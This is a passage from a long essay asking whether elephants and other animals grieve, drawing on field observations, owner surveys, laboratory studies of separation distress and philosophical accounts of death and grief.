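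The researchers had watched the group for hundreds of hours before the deaths and recorded who groomed whom. They could therefore judge Tuck's relationship with Segasira from those records rather than from how Segasira behaved at her body, which would have been circular. But one young male in the Congo groomed a dead stranger for five minutes without a break and was the last to leave. He may have known the stranger years before. If he didn't, his behavior shows that a gorilla can spend a long time at a body without having lost a companion.

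The gorillas were sometimes violent even towards members of their own group. Tuck's older son kicked her body once, and two other males hit it with their fists. They may have been trying to rouse her, expressing frustration or showing off their strength. Between these displays the gorillas often sat quietly around her and stared.

### A wild boar's visits to a dead female

Animals can also visit a carcass many times for reasons that look nothing like mourning. For *Mating Attempts and Sustained Interest Behaviors of Wild Boars*, Inagaki, Okuda and colleagues (2026) placed the carcass of an adult female boar in a Japanese plantation to see which animals would scavenge it. For six weeks, a camera recorded whatever came near.

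An adult male visited the carcass 12 times. During the first two visits he nosed it, rolled it over and mounted it for a total of 12 minutes. On later visits he sniffed it, stepped on it and lay down nearby, and at the end he chewed one of its ribs. He never ate the flesh, so he was probably not coming for food. The researchers found only ten earlier papers on mammals trying to mate with the dead, and seven of those involved a marine mammal.

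According to the paper, his interest lasted about 17 days after his first visit, but the visits it lists span only 12 days, from 6 to 18 October. The 17 days may be counted from 1 October, when monitoring began.

The earlier videos make a sexual motive much more plausible than mourning for a mate, at least at first, and nobody knows whether the male had ever met the female alive. His later visits remain unexplained. One video shows him resting beside her body in the middle of the night, which someone who had seen only that clip might mistake for a vigil. A young female that sometimes came with him showed no apparent interest in the carcass the one time she came alone, so his behaviour may not be typical of boars.

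Related species can respond differently. Popular Science reports that peccaries, pig-like animals of the Americas, visited a dead herd member for ten days, nuzzled the body and drove off coyotes. Wombats have inspected a body over several months.

### Porcupines and coyotes

Gonen (2026), in *מחקר ישראלי* ("Israeli study"), reports on a paper in the journal *Behaviour* by the zoologist Amir Arnon and Torsten Wronski. Trail cameras in Israel's Ramat Hanadiv nature park twice recorded a female golden jackal with a young porcupine she had caught. In one case she had small quills stuck in her nose and chest, which suggests she had hunted the porcupine rather than found it dead. The cameras also recorded porcupines behaving unusually, which Gonen presents as possible mourning.

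Porcupines that have just lost young to a jackal have a reason to search, stay together or, like the scrub jays, become more cautious, whether or not they grieve. To distinguish the effects of loss from those of fear, researchers would need to see how porcupines behave after a jackal visits without catching anything.

LiFO's *Τελικά, θρηνούν τα ζώα;* (2026) ("Do animals grieve, after all?") discusses coyotes, drawing on The New York Times. Coyote pairs stay together for life, groom each other, share food and raise their young together. They are good candidates for grief by Barbara King's definition, since they seem to keep each other company more than survival requires. But a coyote whose mate dies also loses a partner in feeding and protecting the young. If it then travels or calls more, it may be looking for its mate or for a new one, or it may have more work to do.

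### What owners report about dogs and cats

Owners see their pets every day, so they can compare a pet's behaviour before and after a death. *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) grieve over the loss of a conspecific* (Uccheddu, Ronconi and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 426 Italian owners who had lost one dog while another was still alive. Of these, 86% said the surviving dog's behaviour had changed for the worse. Two-thirds said it sought more attention, 57% that it played less, 46% that it was less active and about a third that it ate less. Many of the changes reportedly lasted for months.

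Owners reported more change in the surviving dog when the two dogs had been friendly or were parent and offspring. The length of time the dogs had lived together made no difference. Owners who were more distressed by the death were more likely to say the surviving dog was fearful or had lost its appetite.

Greene and Vonk (2024), in *Is companion animal loss cat-astrophic?*, asked 412 owners about 452 cats that had lost another cat or a dog from the household. The owners reported that after the death the cats slept, ate and played less, hid more, sought more attention and seemed to look for the missing animal. Cats that had got on well with the dead animal reportedly changed more. Owners who grieved more were more likely to say that their cat slept more, hid or spent time alone.

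Projection could explain the link with owners' grief. A sad owner may see a dog lying by the door and think it is waiting for its friend, although it lay there just as often before. In the cat survey, owners reported that their cats slept less overall, but owners who grieved more tended to report more sleep. People often sleep more and withdraw when they are depressed, so some owners may have been projecting their own feelings onto their cats.

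The animal's behaviour may also have changed for reasons other than grief. After one dog in a household dies, the other may get shorter walks, eat at different times and have no playmate. A dog with no playmate will play less even if it is content. And an owner who cries and stays in bed may upset the dog, in which case its distress is real but is a response to the owner.

The finding that surviving dogs changed more when the pair had been friendly is better evidence, because projection alone does not obviously predict it. But the same owner described both the friendship and the change, usually after the death, and someone who remembers two dogs as devoted to each other will probably expect the survivor to grieve. Owners who noticed a dramatic change may also have been more likely to answer the survey, so 86% is probably too high an estimate for dogs in general.

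Activity-tracking collars and weighed meals would improve the evidence considerably. If dogs were already wearing the collars when a companion died, researchers could check whether the survivors really became less active, and whether this happened even when the owner was not very upset. As with elephants, it would also help to compare deaths with cases where a companion moved away.

### Why a lack of visible mourning is weak evidence

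Several distantly related groups of mammals investigate their dead, and mothers are often the most persistent. Where observers knew the relationships beforehand, as with Tuck and Eleanor, a close companion stayed longest. How the animals respond varies much more. An orca lifts her dead calf, a humpback stays beside hers on the seabed, and a male gorilla beats his chest. Primates within one population may carry, ignore or eat a dead infant.

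Some of this variation comes from what animals can physically do. Popular Science notes that lemurs are not well adapted to carrying their young, because living infants cling on. A lemur that leaves her dead infant behind may feel as much as a chimpanzee that carries hers for a week.

Other responses to death go unseen. In Live Science's *'It is extremely rare to witness'*, Meynecke says scientists have described only about 20 humpback births, none of them a stillbirth. Humpbacks might therefore have attended their stillborn calves for millions of years without anyone noticing. Scientists only recently documented leopard seal mothers attending dead pups for the first time (Nautilus, 2025).

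Failing to see mourning is strong evidence against grief only if we would probably have seen mourning in an animal that grieved. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a species grieves. If it does, we have a 10% chance of seeing mourning behaviour during our study, and if it doesn't, we have a 2% chance of seeing something that looks like it. If we then see nothing, the probability of grief falls only to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.98), or about 48%. If we had a 90% chance of seeing mourning in a species that grieves, the same result would reduce the probability to about 9%.

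These figures are invented, but most wild mammals are probably much closer to the first case. Few people have watched known individuals of those species for weeks after a companion died. Even a careful observer would miss grief that did not change the animal's behavior, and many wild animals cannot change their behavior much without putting themselves at risk.

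## Laboratory studies of separation and loss

A grieving animal may not show its grief, so researchers have also looked for the mechanism of grief in the brain. They can separate a laboratory animal from its companion, give it a drug or damage part of its brain, and see what changes. These experiments have used guinea pigs, dogs, monkeys and small rodents called voles, so their relevance to elephants depends on how much of the mechanism mammals share.

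### Panksepp's PANIC/GRIEF system

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed that all mammals inherit seven basic emotional systems, located mainly in the older parts of the brain beneath its outer layer, the cortex. He called one of them PANIC/GRIEF, using capitals to distinguish the brain system from the everyday emotions. This system produces separation distress, the calling and searching of a young animal parted from its mother. Panksepp thought adult grief uses the same system.

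*Emotional pain in non-human mammals* (Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers used electrodes to stimulate certain sites deep in animals' brains, producing full distress calls. The sites included the periaqueductal grey, in the brainstem, and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small structure in the forebrain. Animals without a neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals, also called, so the brain can produce the call without a neocortex.

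These animals may not have felt distress, since a current might simply drive the muscles that make the call. Mota-Rojas and colleagues also warn against equating distress calls with evidence of grief or depression.

Testing whether an animal tries to stop the stimulation is more informative. According to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, Panksepp found one kind of stimulation that made rats attack other rats in apparent rage, and another that made them quietly bite a mouse. The rats would work to turn the first kind off and the second kind on. Both kinds made them attack, so something besides the movements must explain this difference. But these experiments were about aggression, so they support Panksepp's general approach more than his account of separation.

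### Morphine, naloxone and separation calls

Panksepp and Barbara Herman suspected that attachment works rather like an addiction. They hypothesized that a mother's company releases endorphins, the brain's own opioids, in her young, and that separation causes something like withdrawal. If so, morphine, an opioid, should quiet a separated animal, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, should make it call more.

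Herman and Panksepp (1978), in *Effects of Morphine and Naloxone on Separation Distress and Approach Attachment*, tested the two drugs on guinea pigs. They injected each animal, waited half an hour, put it alone in a sound-insulated box and counted its calls. For comparison, they also tested each animal after an injection of salt water.

| Drug and dose per kg | Age group | Change in calls | Change in movement |
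|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine, 0.25 mg | Infants | 35% fewer | None detected |
| Morphine, 0.50 mg | Infants | 61% fewer | None detected |
| Morphine, 0.75 mg | Infants | 75% fewer | None detected |
| Morphine, 5 mg | Infants | About 94% fewer | About 82% less |
| Naloxone, 1 mg | Infants | 5% more (not significant) | 164% more |
| Naloxone, 1 mg | Juveniles | About 26% more | None detected |
| Naloxone, 1 mg | Adults | 52% more | None detected |

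Mota-Rojas and colleagues write that low doses of morphine in this study cut infants' calls to about 6% of baseline, and that naloxone raised them by 52%. Both figures are in the original paper, but the summary misdescribes them. Calls fell to 6% at the highest of the seven morphine doses, which also made the animals move much less. The 52% increase was in nine adults. Infants already called about 157 times a minute without naloxone, and Herman and Panksepp think they had little room to call more.

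The corrected figures still support the hypothesis. An infant that calls 75% less but moves as much as before is probably not just sedated. However, the infants given low doses crossed only about two floor squares per test without morphine, so any slowing from sedation would have been hard to detect. Herman and Panksepp acknowledge this and recommend repeating the test with a more sensitive measure. They also observed that, even on the highest dose, the animals scurried away as usual when someone tried to catch them.

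Morphine might also dull unpleasant states in general, and if so, the results would be weak evidence about attachment. Herman and Panksepp accept that endorphins may have this broader role. But they cite earlier work in which sedatives, tranquillisers and anti-anxiety drugs quieted separated puppies only at toxic doses, so calming an animal is not enough to stop its calls.

In a second experiment, the researchers put the mother in a wire cage in one corner of the box. Juveniles spent 71% of their time in the two squares nearest her, while other juveniles, tested with an empty cage, spent 23% of their time near it. Juveniles given 2.5 mg of morphine stayed near their mothers for significantly less time, as if they needed her less. This dose also made them less active, which could have slowed their approach, since each started in the corner farthest from her. But morphine did not reduce the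 time that other juveniles spent near the empty cage, so slower movement is probably not the whole explanation.

Panksepp (1978), in *The biology of social attachments*, reports that low doses of opioids also greatly reduced crying in isolated puppies. Panksepp, Herman and Vilberg (1980), in *Endogenous opioids and social behavior*, report a similar effect in chicks. The chicks matter to the argument about elephants because birds are much more distantly related to guinea pigs than elephants are.

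### Monkeys with damage to the cingulate cortex

The cortex seems to affect whether a monkey calls when it is alone. Researchers have concentrated on the anterior cingulate cortex, which is towards the front of the inner surface of each half of the brain. According to *The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare*, stimulating this region can produce distress calls, as stimulating the deeper sites does.

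Mota-Rojas and colleagues report that infant macaques with damage to this region made fewer than 10 distress calls a minute, compared with more than 20 in undamaged infants. Squirrel monkeys made more than 10 isolation calls a minute before researchers removed parts of their cortex and none afterwards.

The deeper brain circuits can probably produce a call by themselves, while the cingulate cortex helps to start one when a monkey finds itself alone. This would explain why animals with no neocortex still called when an electrode prompted them.

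It is less clear whether the damaged monkeys were less distressed. In another experiment that Mota-Rojas and colleagues describe, macaques with cingulate damage on both sides made about 20 social contacts in ten minutes, compared with 60 for undamaged animals. They were also less active, so the damage affected much more than their response to separation. A quiet monkey may still be under stress, since *On the nature of grief* notes that cortisol kept rising in separated squirrel monkeys even as they called less. Researchers could check whether cortisol rises in isolated monkeys with cingulate damage. If it does, the damage may have stopped the calls without removing the distress.

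Even infant monkeys with intact brains often become quiet during long separations from their mothers. In experiments that began in the 1960s, separated infants first called and moved about a great deal, which researchers named protest. Some later sat hunched and inactive, which researchers named despair. These infants still reacted quickly to food or a threat and recovered when their mothers returned, so exhaustion alone does not explain their inactivity.

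An infant's reaction to separation from its mother depended heavily on its other relationships. Bonnet macaque infants, which grow up with several familiar females, rarely reached despair, while pigtail macaque infants, whose mothers keep them away from others, often did. Adoption by a familiar female did not ease a pigtail infant's reaction if the two had no earlier attachment. Existing attachments to other adults, rather than care alone, therefore seemed to protect infants. Elephant calves also grow up among several females, so researchers studying orphans should record which females each calf was close to before its mother died.

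### Prairie voles that lose a partner

Most separation experiments used infants, which need their mothers to survive. Researchers can study separation in adult prairie voles because males and females form lasting pairs.

In *The CRF System Mediates Increased Passive Stress-Coping Behavior*, Bosch, Nair and colleagues (2009) housed each male with either an unfamiliar female or a brother. After five days, they separated half of the males in each group from their partners. The brothers had lived apart since weaning, so males in both groups had recently spent the same amount of time with their partners.

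About four days later, the researchers put the males in water and recorded how long they swam or floated. They also hung the males briefly by the tail to see how much they struggled. Males that had lost a female were more passive than males that still had one. Losing a brother had no such effect, so being alone was not enough to cause the passivity. A standard test of anxiety showed no change.

In Scientific American's *Love Hurts*, Bosch recalls that some separated males floated for minutes and a viewer could easily pick them out on video. Bosch's expectations could also have influenced the early scores. He had handled the animals and scored them live, according to *Family life and its consequences* (Ahern, 2010), a dissertation by a member of the team. Ahern scored the final experiment from video without knowing which treatment each vole had received.

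The males that lost a female also had heavier adrenal glands and more corticosterone, the main glucocorticoid in voles. Living with a female had raised the activity of the gene for corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, one of the sites where stimulation produces distress calls. CRF starts the hormonal stress response and also acts within the brain, so forming a bond may prepare the brain to react strongly if the partner disappears.

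When the researchers infused a drug that blocks CRF receptors into the males' brains, separation no longer made them more passive. The drug did not disrupt the bond. Tests with more selective drugs showed that both known types of CRF receptor were involved.

Bosch and colleagues speculate that CRF causes an unpleasant feeling that encourages separated partners to find each other. Floating is only weak evidence of such a feeling, since it also saves energy, and an animal could switch to it without feeling anything. Searching is a more direct sign that a male wants his partner back. *On the nature of grief* describes later work in which separated males spent more time investigating their partner's scent, but not a stranger's. About 30% of males do not come to prefer the female they live with, and these males did not search more or become more passive after losing her. The response seems to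 depend on the bond, and not only on losing a mate.

In *Oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens shell reverses CRFR2-evoked passive stress-coping*, Bosch and colleagues (2016) traced part of the mechanism to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Losing a partner activates CRF receptors there, which suppresses the release of the bonding hormone oxytocin. Infusing oxytocin into the region returned the males' behaviour to normal. Males that still had their partners also became passive when the researchers reduced the number of their oxytocin receptors.

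This fits Panksepp's proposal fairly well. According to Mota-Rojas and colleagues, CRF excites the separation-distress circuits, and opioids and oxytocin inhibit them.

Findings from titi monkeys, which also live in pairs, fit this pattern less well. The monkeys call, move about and produce more cortisol when parted from a mate, but not when parted from other relatives. In *Interactions between the κ opioid system, corticotropin-releasing hormone and oxytocin*, Bales and Rogers (2022) describe brain scans of males separated for two days or two weeks. Several regions took up less glucose, the brain's main fuel, including the periaqueductal grey. If this region helps to generate separation distress, we might expect it to use more fuel during a separation. The scans may be too coarse to settle the matter, because the region has several functions and lower activity across it could mask a small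 active circuit.

Voles eventually adapt to separation from a partner. In *Prolonged partner separation erodes nucleus accumbens transcriptional signatures of pair bonding*, Sadino, Bradeen and colleagues (2023) found that bonding changes which genes are active in the nucleus accumbens. Two days of separation barely affected this pattern, but after four weeks it had almost disappeared. By then the males could bond with a new partner, although they still preferred the old one. Similarly, many widowed people can love someone new while still loving the person who died.

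### Why separation is not the same as death

The missing voles were alive in other cages, so the experiments show how a vole responds to a partner's absence, not to a partner's death. Mota-Rojas and colleagues distinguish separation distress from human grief, which follows the recognition that a loss is permanent. The experiments do not show that the males thought their partners were gone for good.

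For a male vole that never sees a body, his mate's death may be much the same as separation. A wild male whose mate is killed by a hawk while she is away knows only that she has not come back. The experiments are therefore a reasonable model of unexplained absence, but a poor model of an elephant standing beside a dead companion she can touch and smell.

Limited evidence suggests that contact with a companion's body affects how an animal responds to the loss. In Ricci-Bonot and colleagues' survey of horse owners, horses that had spent time with a dead companion reportedly showed fewer lasting changes in calling and arousal than horses that had not. But dog owners reported no such difference, and the horse owners decided which animals saw a body. Researchers could test the effect in voles by letting some spend an hour with a partner that has died of natural causes. Even if those voles searched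 less afterwards, they might only be avoiding a smell of death or disease.

### LeDoux's objection

Even if elephants have every circuit described so far, Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies how rats respond to threats, would still question whether this shows that they feel anything. A rat that has learned that a light predicts an electric shock will freeze when the light comes on. LeDoux (2014) argues that the circuits that produce this response work without consciousness and contribute only indirectly to conscious fear. In his view, conscious emotions arise in the cortex.

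LeDoux's research is about threats, but the same argument applies to separation. A circuit could make a lone guinea pig call, and morphine could quiet the animal, without it feeling lonely. *Toward a radically embodied neuroscience of attachment and relationships* argues that many attachment responses need no inner representation of the missing animal. In rats, for example, artificial warmth and softness like the mother's can reduce or remove some effects of isolation. This weakens the case that a rat pup misses its mother in particular, but the pup could still feel miserable when it is cold and alone.

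LeDoux (2015) explains that he set aside the question of whether animals have feelings so that he could study what scientists can measure, whichever way the debate about animal consciousness turns out. He does not claim that animals lack feelings.

Panksepp's supporters can reply that rats work to switch some kinds of brain stimulation on and others off, which would be hard to explain if the stimulation merely moved their muscles. This is a good reply to the claim that the circuits only control movement, but it does not fully answer LeDoux, who could say that an animal might learn to seek or avoid a stimulus without consciously liking or disliking it.

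Human patients provide a different kind of evidence because they can describe what they feel. Mota-Rojas and colleagues cite a report in which electrical stimulation of the brain produced despair that ended when the current stopped. They also cite scans showing that deep brain structures and the anterior cingulate cortex are both active during profound sadness. They conclude that the deep structures generate the raw feeling of grief and that the cortex regulates it.

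This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The stimulation shows that a current can cause real misery when nothing sad has happened. But the patients had a working cortex, and the current could have caused the feeling by changing activity there. A person also needs the cortex to describe a feeling, so it would be very hard to learn from testimony whether the deep structures can feel something by themselves.

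The philosopher Andrea Scarantino thinks part of the disagreement is about words. Scarantino (2018) proposes using terms such as "fear" for states that motivate behaviour, whether or not they involve feelings. If we used "grief" this way, we could say that a separated vole grieves and leave open whether it feels anything. This usage would be clear enough among scientists, but it would not help someone who needs to know whether an elephant is suffering in order to decide how to treat it.

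Elephants have a large cortex, so LeDoux's view does not rule out feelings in them, but it requires more evidence than Panksepp's. If Panksepp is right, finding an active PANIC/GRIEF system in a bereaved elephant would be strong evidence that she felt distress. In a New York University press release, LeDoux says that "we will never know what an animal feels", but that researchers could have some basis for speculating. They would first have to distinguish the brain activity behind conscious feelings in people from the activity behind unconscious responses, and then find similar activity in the corresponding regions of an animal's brain.

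### How far shared ancestry can take us

There seem to be no recordings of elephants' brain activity after a separation or a death. Two reviews, Mota-Rojas and colleagues and *On the nature of grief*, discuss how elephants behave in response to death, but neither cites such a recording. This is not surprising, since an awake elephant cannot lie still in a scanner, and few people would want to put electrodes in its brain.

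Any claim about how an elephant's brain responds to loss is therefore an inference from other species, and that inference is stronger for some parts of the mechanism than for others.

The case for extending these findings to elephants is strongest for the basic separation system. Guinea pigs, dogs and monkeys are more closely related to one another than to elephants, so a trait found only in those three could have evolved after their ancestors split from the elephants' ancestors. The findings in chicks make this much less likely. If birds and mammals inherited the opioid control of separation calls from a common ancestor, elephants probably inherited it too. This control could have evolved separately in birds and mammals, but *On the nature of grief* reports that infant separation calls have a similar structure in mammals, birds and crocodilians. Elephants almost certainly have opioid receptors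 that work much as ours do, because vets use opioid drugs to immobilise them.

Experiments on mates, including those on voles, are a weaker guide to elephants than experiments on mothers and infants. Pair bonding evolved separately in several groups of animals, and female elephants live with their relatives, not with a mate. *On the nature of grief* argues that different kinds of bond use the same set of brain chemicals, so losing any bond should cause similar distress. This is plausible, but titi monkeys respond to losing a mate and not to losing other relatives, so sharing these chemicals does not make every bond work the same way.

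Shared ancestry is least useful for predicting details, such as how long an adult elephant stays distressed or whether seeing a body changes her response. Even closely related species can differ greatly in such details, as the bonnet and pigtail macaques did.

Researchers could make the inference more secure without harming any elephants. Coyotes that had lost a mate had changes in the CRF receptors in their brains. Researchers could similarly study the brains of elephants that die naturally, mapping their CRF, opioid and oxytocin receptors and comparing them with those of other mammals. If records showed which elephants had recently lost a close companion, researchers could also compare those elephants with the rest. They would need to preserve the tissue quickly, which is difficult in the wild, so zoos would probably be the best place to start.

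## Whether the evidence points to feeling or to instinct

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes argued that an animal acts as it does because of the way its organs are arranged. He compared animals to clocks, which understand nothing but tell the time more accurately than people do. Some of his followers took this to mean that a howling dog feels nothing. But in a letter of 1649 Descartes accepted that animals have sensation, so far as it depends on bodily organs, and scholars still disagree about whether he thought they could suffer.

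Charles Darwin took a very different view in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), where he treated human emotions as an inheritance from animal ancestors. He cited a London Zoo keeper who had several times seen tears run down an old female elephant's face when the zoo took a young elephant away. Tears are weak evidence because elephants lack the duct that drains fluid from the eye into the nose, but Darwin's general argument doesn't depend on them. If human brains developed gradually from those of other mammals, it would be surprising if only humans had emotions. According to Nautilus, however, Darwin thought animals could not understand that they could die.

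People who ask whether elephants mourn out of feeling or instinct usually have something like this disagreement in mind. But an instinct can be felt, so the two answers do not exclude each other.

### Instincts that are felt

Whether a response is inherited and whether it is felt are separate questions. Hunger and the narrowing of the pupils in bright light are both inherited responses, but people feel only the hunger. Learned responses vary in the same way. A man who has learned to dread the dentist's drill feels that dread intensely, while a practised typist feels almost nothing as her fingers find the keys.

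"Instinct" sometimes has the narrower meaning of a rigid response to a single cue. In *Death is common, so is understanding it* (2020), the philosopher Susana Monsó and the animal cognition researcher Antonio Osuna-Mascaró contrast the stereotyped way ants and other social insects dispose of corpses with the varied ways many birds and mammals respond to them. They argue that when one kind of stimulus can lead to grooming, aggression, carrying or sex, some cognitive process probably lies between the stimulus and the response.

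Elephants clearly belong with the birds and other mammals here. Grace tried to lift Eleanor, Maui rocked above her, and the young males at Addo sat on a dead rival. No single smell could produce all these responses. But flexible behaviour does not have to involve feeling. Sleepwalkers can open doors and walk around furniture, apparently with little or no awareness.

An animal can also respond by instinct and with feeling at the same time. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró mention evidence that the chemical smell of a corpse automatically puts people on guard. A widow whose body reacts this way may still be heartbroken, so an automatic response in an elephant would not show that the elephant feels nothing.

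### Gathering at a body to learn about danger

A carcass can spread disease and attract predators, so it is puzzling that evolution has not stopped animals from gathering around one. The zoologists Jacob Dembitzer and Dror Ben-Ami offered an answer in the journal *Ethology* in September 2026, proposing that such gatherings spread information about danger. As Apelblat explains their idea, a parent, offspring or mate of the dead animal becomes distressed and behaves unusually. Others notice and approach, out of curiosity or to comfort the bereaved animal, and so have a chance to learn about the danger. The gathering may also help the survivors strengthen their bonds and settle their ranks.

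Dembitzer and Ben-Ami treat emotion as part of the mechanism, so people misread such theories when they describe them as showing that the animals are "only" gathering information. Dembitzer told Apelblat that various emotions bring the animals together, "including, perhaps, grief".

Still, the theory could be true even if the elephants felt nothing. A mother that calls and paces beside her dead calf will attract attention whether or not she is unhappy. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if a mechanism with feeling and one without produced the same behaviour and used the same resources, selection would favour neither. Dembitzer compares the gatherings to human funerals, where people also exchange information, such as how the person died. Even if evolution favoured funerals for that reason, the mourners would still be sad.

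The proposal fits elephants only partly, and it fits the scrub jays much better. Grace came to Eleanor while Maya was walking away, and Sage came when Eleanor's whole family was far off, so a distressed relative probably did not attract either visitor.

Adult elephants also have few predators apart from humans. They often return to a carcass, whereas an animal that has learned a place is dangerous should usually avoid it. Dembitzer and Ben-Ami themselves suggest studying whether animals return to the site of a death or stay away. It is more plausible that elephants visiting a carcass learn who has died, which would also be useful because a death can change which elephants lead, compete or keep company.

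A gathering that spreads information about danger is also weak evidence of how the same species responds to losing a companion. Discover's *Animals Respond to Death in Many Ways* reports that crows shown a dead crow had no activity in the amygdala, a brain region the article links to social memory, and concludes that crows are unlikely to be mourning at these gatherings. But if the dead crow was a stranger, they had no reason to miss it, and the result would reveal little about a crow that had lost its mate.

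### The minimal concept of death

Some philosophers and scientists think an animal can grieve only if it understands that its companion is dead. How hard this condition is to meet depends on what understanding death involves.

Developmental psychologists divide a mature human concept of death into seven parts. Death stops the body and mind from working, it is permanent, it happens to all living things, it will happen to oneself, nobody can avoid it forever, it has causes, and its timing is uncertain. Monsó argues that only the first two are essential. On her definition, an animal has a minimal concept of death if it can classify some dead individuals as dead with some reliability, where "dead" applies to an individual that:

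- belongs to a kind the animal expects to do what living things do,
- does none of those things, and
- cannot start doing them again.

Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró defend the omissions with two thought experiments. Suppose medicine could postpone death forever. People would no longer think of death as inevitable, but a man killed in a car crash would be dead in the same sense as before. Or suppose someone believed that people died at random. She would be wrong about the causes of death but could still understand that her dead neighbour would never walk or speak again.

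They use another example to answer the claim that an animal must understand that the dead no longer think in order to have a concept of death. If scientists discovered a new process in the living human body, we would not say that everyone before the discovery lacked a concept of death because they did not know that death stopped this process. Similarly, an animal that knows nothing about minds can understand death as the end of the things it does know about, such as moving, calling and responding.

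The permanence of death seems harder to grasp, because it involves the future. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró reply that an animal only needs to change what it expects. An elephant that sees a companion asleep still expects her to get up and feed. If that expectation ends when the companion dies and does not return, the elephant has processed the death as permanent without having to imagine the future.

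### Why such a concept might be common

Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró think an animal needs three things to acquire a concept of death: enough intelligence to form and revise expectations, some experience of death, and an emotion or drive that makes it pay attention. More of one can make up for less of another. An intelligent animal may learn from a few deaths, while a less intelligent one may need hundreds. An animal that has lost a close companion may stay with the body long enough to learn from a single death.

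Wild animals have many opportunities to learn about death. About half of the chimpanzees at Mahale in Tanzania die before weaning, and as many as 67% of lion cubs may die. Dead bodies become cold, limp and smelly, so survivors have several ways to notice the change. Predators have a particularly strong reason to learn to recognize death, since prey that only seems dead may run away or injure them.

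The authors also cite prey that play dead. When a Virginia opossum plays dead, its breathing and heart slow, its tongue turns blue, and its glands produce a smell like rot. The opossum needs no idea of death to do this. But the authors argue that these features have little in common except being signs of death, so they are unlikely to have evolved together unless predators recognised death.

This argument is ingenious but not conclusive. Rotten meat can make a predator ill, so a predator might simply avoid prey that looks and smells bad, and each additional sign could strengthen this aversion. The predator could learn which meat to leave alone without understanding that the opossum could never get up again.

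Elephants appear to meet all three conditions. They live for decades, recognise many individuals and form strong bonds. This is a good reason to think that elephants can acquire a minimal concept of death. It does not show that Maya had one, or that she used it when she stood beside Eleanor.

### Objections to the minimal concept

James Anderson, a primatologist who studies how apes respond to death, accepts that animals probably first grasp that the dead no longer function and that death is permanent. But he told Nautilus that this impression is too dim to count as understanding death, and that a meaningful concept also requires some grasp of causes and perhaps of death's universality. Osuna-Mascaró replies that even a concept that matters to us doesn't require these additions. Young children's grief supports his reply, because a child whose rabbit dies can be devastated without knowing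 why it died or that everyone else will die too.

André Gonçalves, who led the chimpanzee skull study, doubts that many animals can extend what they learn from one death to other situations. This seems the more serious objection. If an elephant stops expecting her dead sister to move but learns nothing she can apply to the next carcass, she has changed her expectations about one elephant, and it is a stretch to say that she has a concept of death. Monsó's definition requires some reliability in classifying the dead, and nobody has properly tested whether elephants have it.

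A critic could also complain that if researchers require so little for a concept of death, they will find that many animals have one. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró accept that they require little and argue that they should, because the interesting question is whether animals have any concept of death at all. They agree that the human concept may be unique in many ways. Much of this dispute is therefore about which question to ask, and someone can accept their answer without thinking that an elephant contemplates mortality. Anderson estimates that elephants and dolphins understand death about as well as a human adolescent does. That estimate goes far beyond the elephant evidence, which does not even establish that elephants regard a particular death as permanent.

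An elephant could have a concept of death without grieving. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró point out that an animal might understand a death and be pleased to rise in rank, hungry for the meat, or indifferent. They therefore object to researchers' focus on behaviour that resembles human mourning. An orca that let her dead calf sink might understand its death better than one that carried hers for 17 days. They describe a gorilla who hesitated several times over leaving her dead infant, gently pulled its leg a few times and then left for good. Few people would photograph her departure, but it could be evidence that she understood the death.

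### What philosophers think grief requires

Definitions of grief vary greatly in strictness. Under Barbara King's, an animal grieves if it freely chose the companionship and its routine changes after the companion dies, so elephants can qualify. In a friendly review of King's book *How Animals Grieve*, the philosopher Clark Glymour describes the book as mostly a collection of anecdotes. Much of the evidence is indeed anecdotal, but that is not a reason to make the definition stricter.

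Other accounts start from the grief of human adults. Millar (2024), in *Can Animals Grieve?*, explains several of them before arguing that animals can grieve. The most restrictive is Svend Brinkmann's. In his view, grief requires understanding that death, including one's own, is inevitable, and a dog whose owner disappears has only separation anxiety.

Michael Cholbi connects grief to practical identity, the description under which a person values herself and decides what she has reason to do. A woman who has thought of herself as a wife for forty years may not know how to live when her husband dies. Matthew Ratcliffe emphasises the projects, commitments and pastimes that structure a life. If a couple have planned their retirement around each other and one of them dies, the other loses that future as well as a companion. Elephants presumably do not describe themselves in this way or make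 such long-term plans.

Cholbi's and Ratcliffe's accounts explain very well why bereavement is so disruptive for people, but they are less convincing as minimum requirements for grief. Ratcliffe says his subject is distinctively human and allows that animals may grieve in some other sense. Brinkmann does mean to exclude animals, but his condition would also exclude young children, who may not have a mature understanding of death until about age ten.

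Millar argues that the understanding in grief is mainly practical. She describes young children at their mother's funeral who kept running up to the coffin to kiss her. They seemed disappointed each time, and it turned out they were hoping she would wake up like Snow White. They had not yet accepted that she was dead, but it would be odd to say their grief began only when an adult corrected them. For Millar, grieving is partly coming to grasp a loss, as habits and expectations involving the dead person keep failing. An elephant can have such habits and expectations without being able to put them into words.

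Millar also considers whether animals can miss a particular individual. Brinkmann imagines a dog whose owner is replaced by an identical twin who looks and smells the same. The dog would presumably be just as affectionate, which Brinkmann takes to show that it never loved its owner as an individual. Millar replies that a person would also be fooled if a perfect duplicate secretly replaced their partner. There is also direct evidence that animals can recognise individuals after long periods. Northern fur seal mothers and their young, for example, have recognised each other's calls after four years.

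Millar thinks that animals' sense of time differs from people's in degree. Bonobos and orangutans have kept a tool for up to 14 hours to use later. People plan much further ahead, but losing a companion can disrupt a life without such distant plans. Very old people, for example, may have few plans left but still grieve for a husband or wife.

Millar's account of grief excludes ants but not elephants. It requires that an animal respond to a death flexibly and be able to get things wrong, for instance by searching for a companion that no longer exists. The loss must also disrupt a life in which that particular companion had a place.

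Millar is persuasive that grief does not require thoughts about mortality, but it is harder to conclude from her account that a grieving animal feels anything. An animal could have expectations about a companion, search when those expectations failed and gradually adjust, all without feeling. The psychologist David Stahlman told Discover that missing someone means having a repertoire of behaviour directed at a person who can no longer respond, and that he sees no reason why this should not happen in social animals. He is probably right, but an animal could behave this way whether or not it is sad.

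### Grieving a death and suffering an absence

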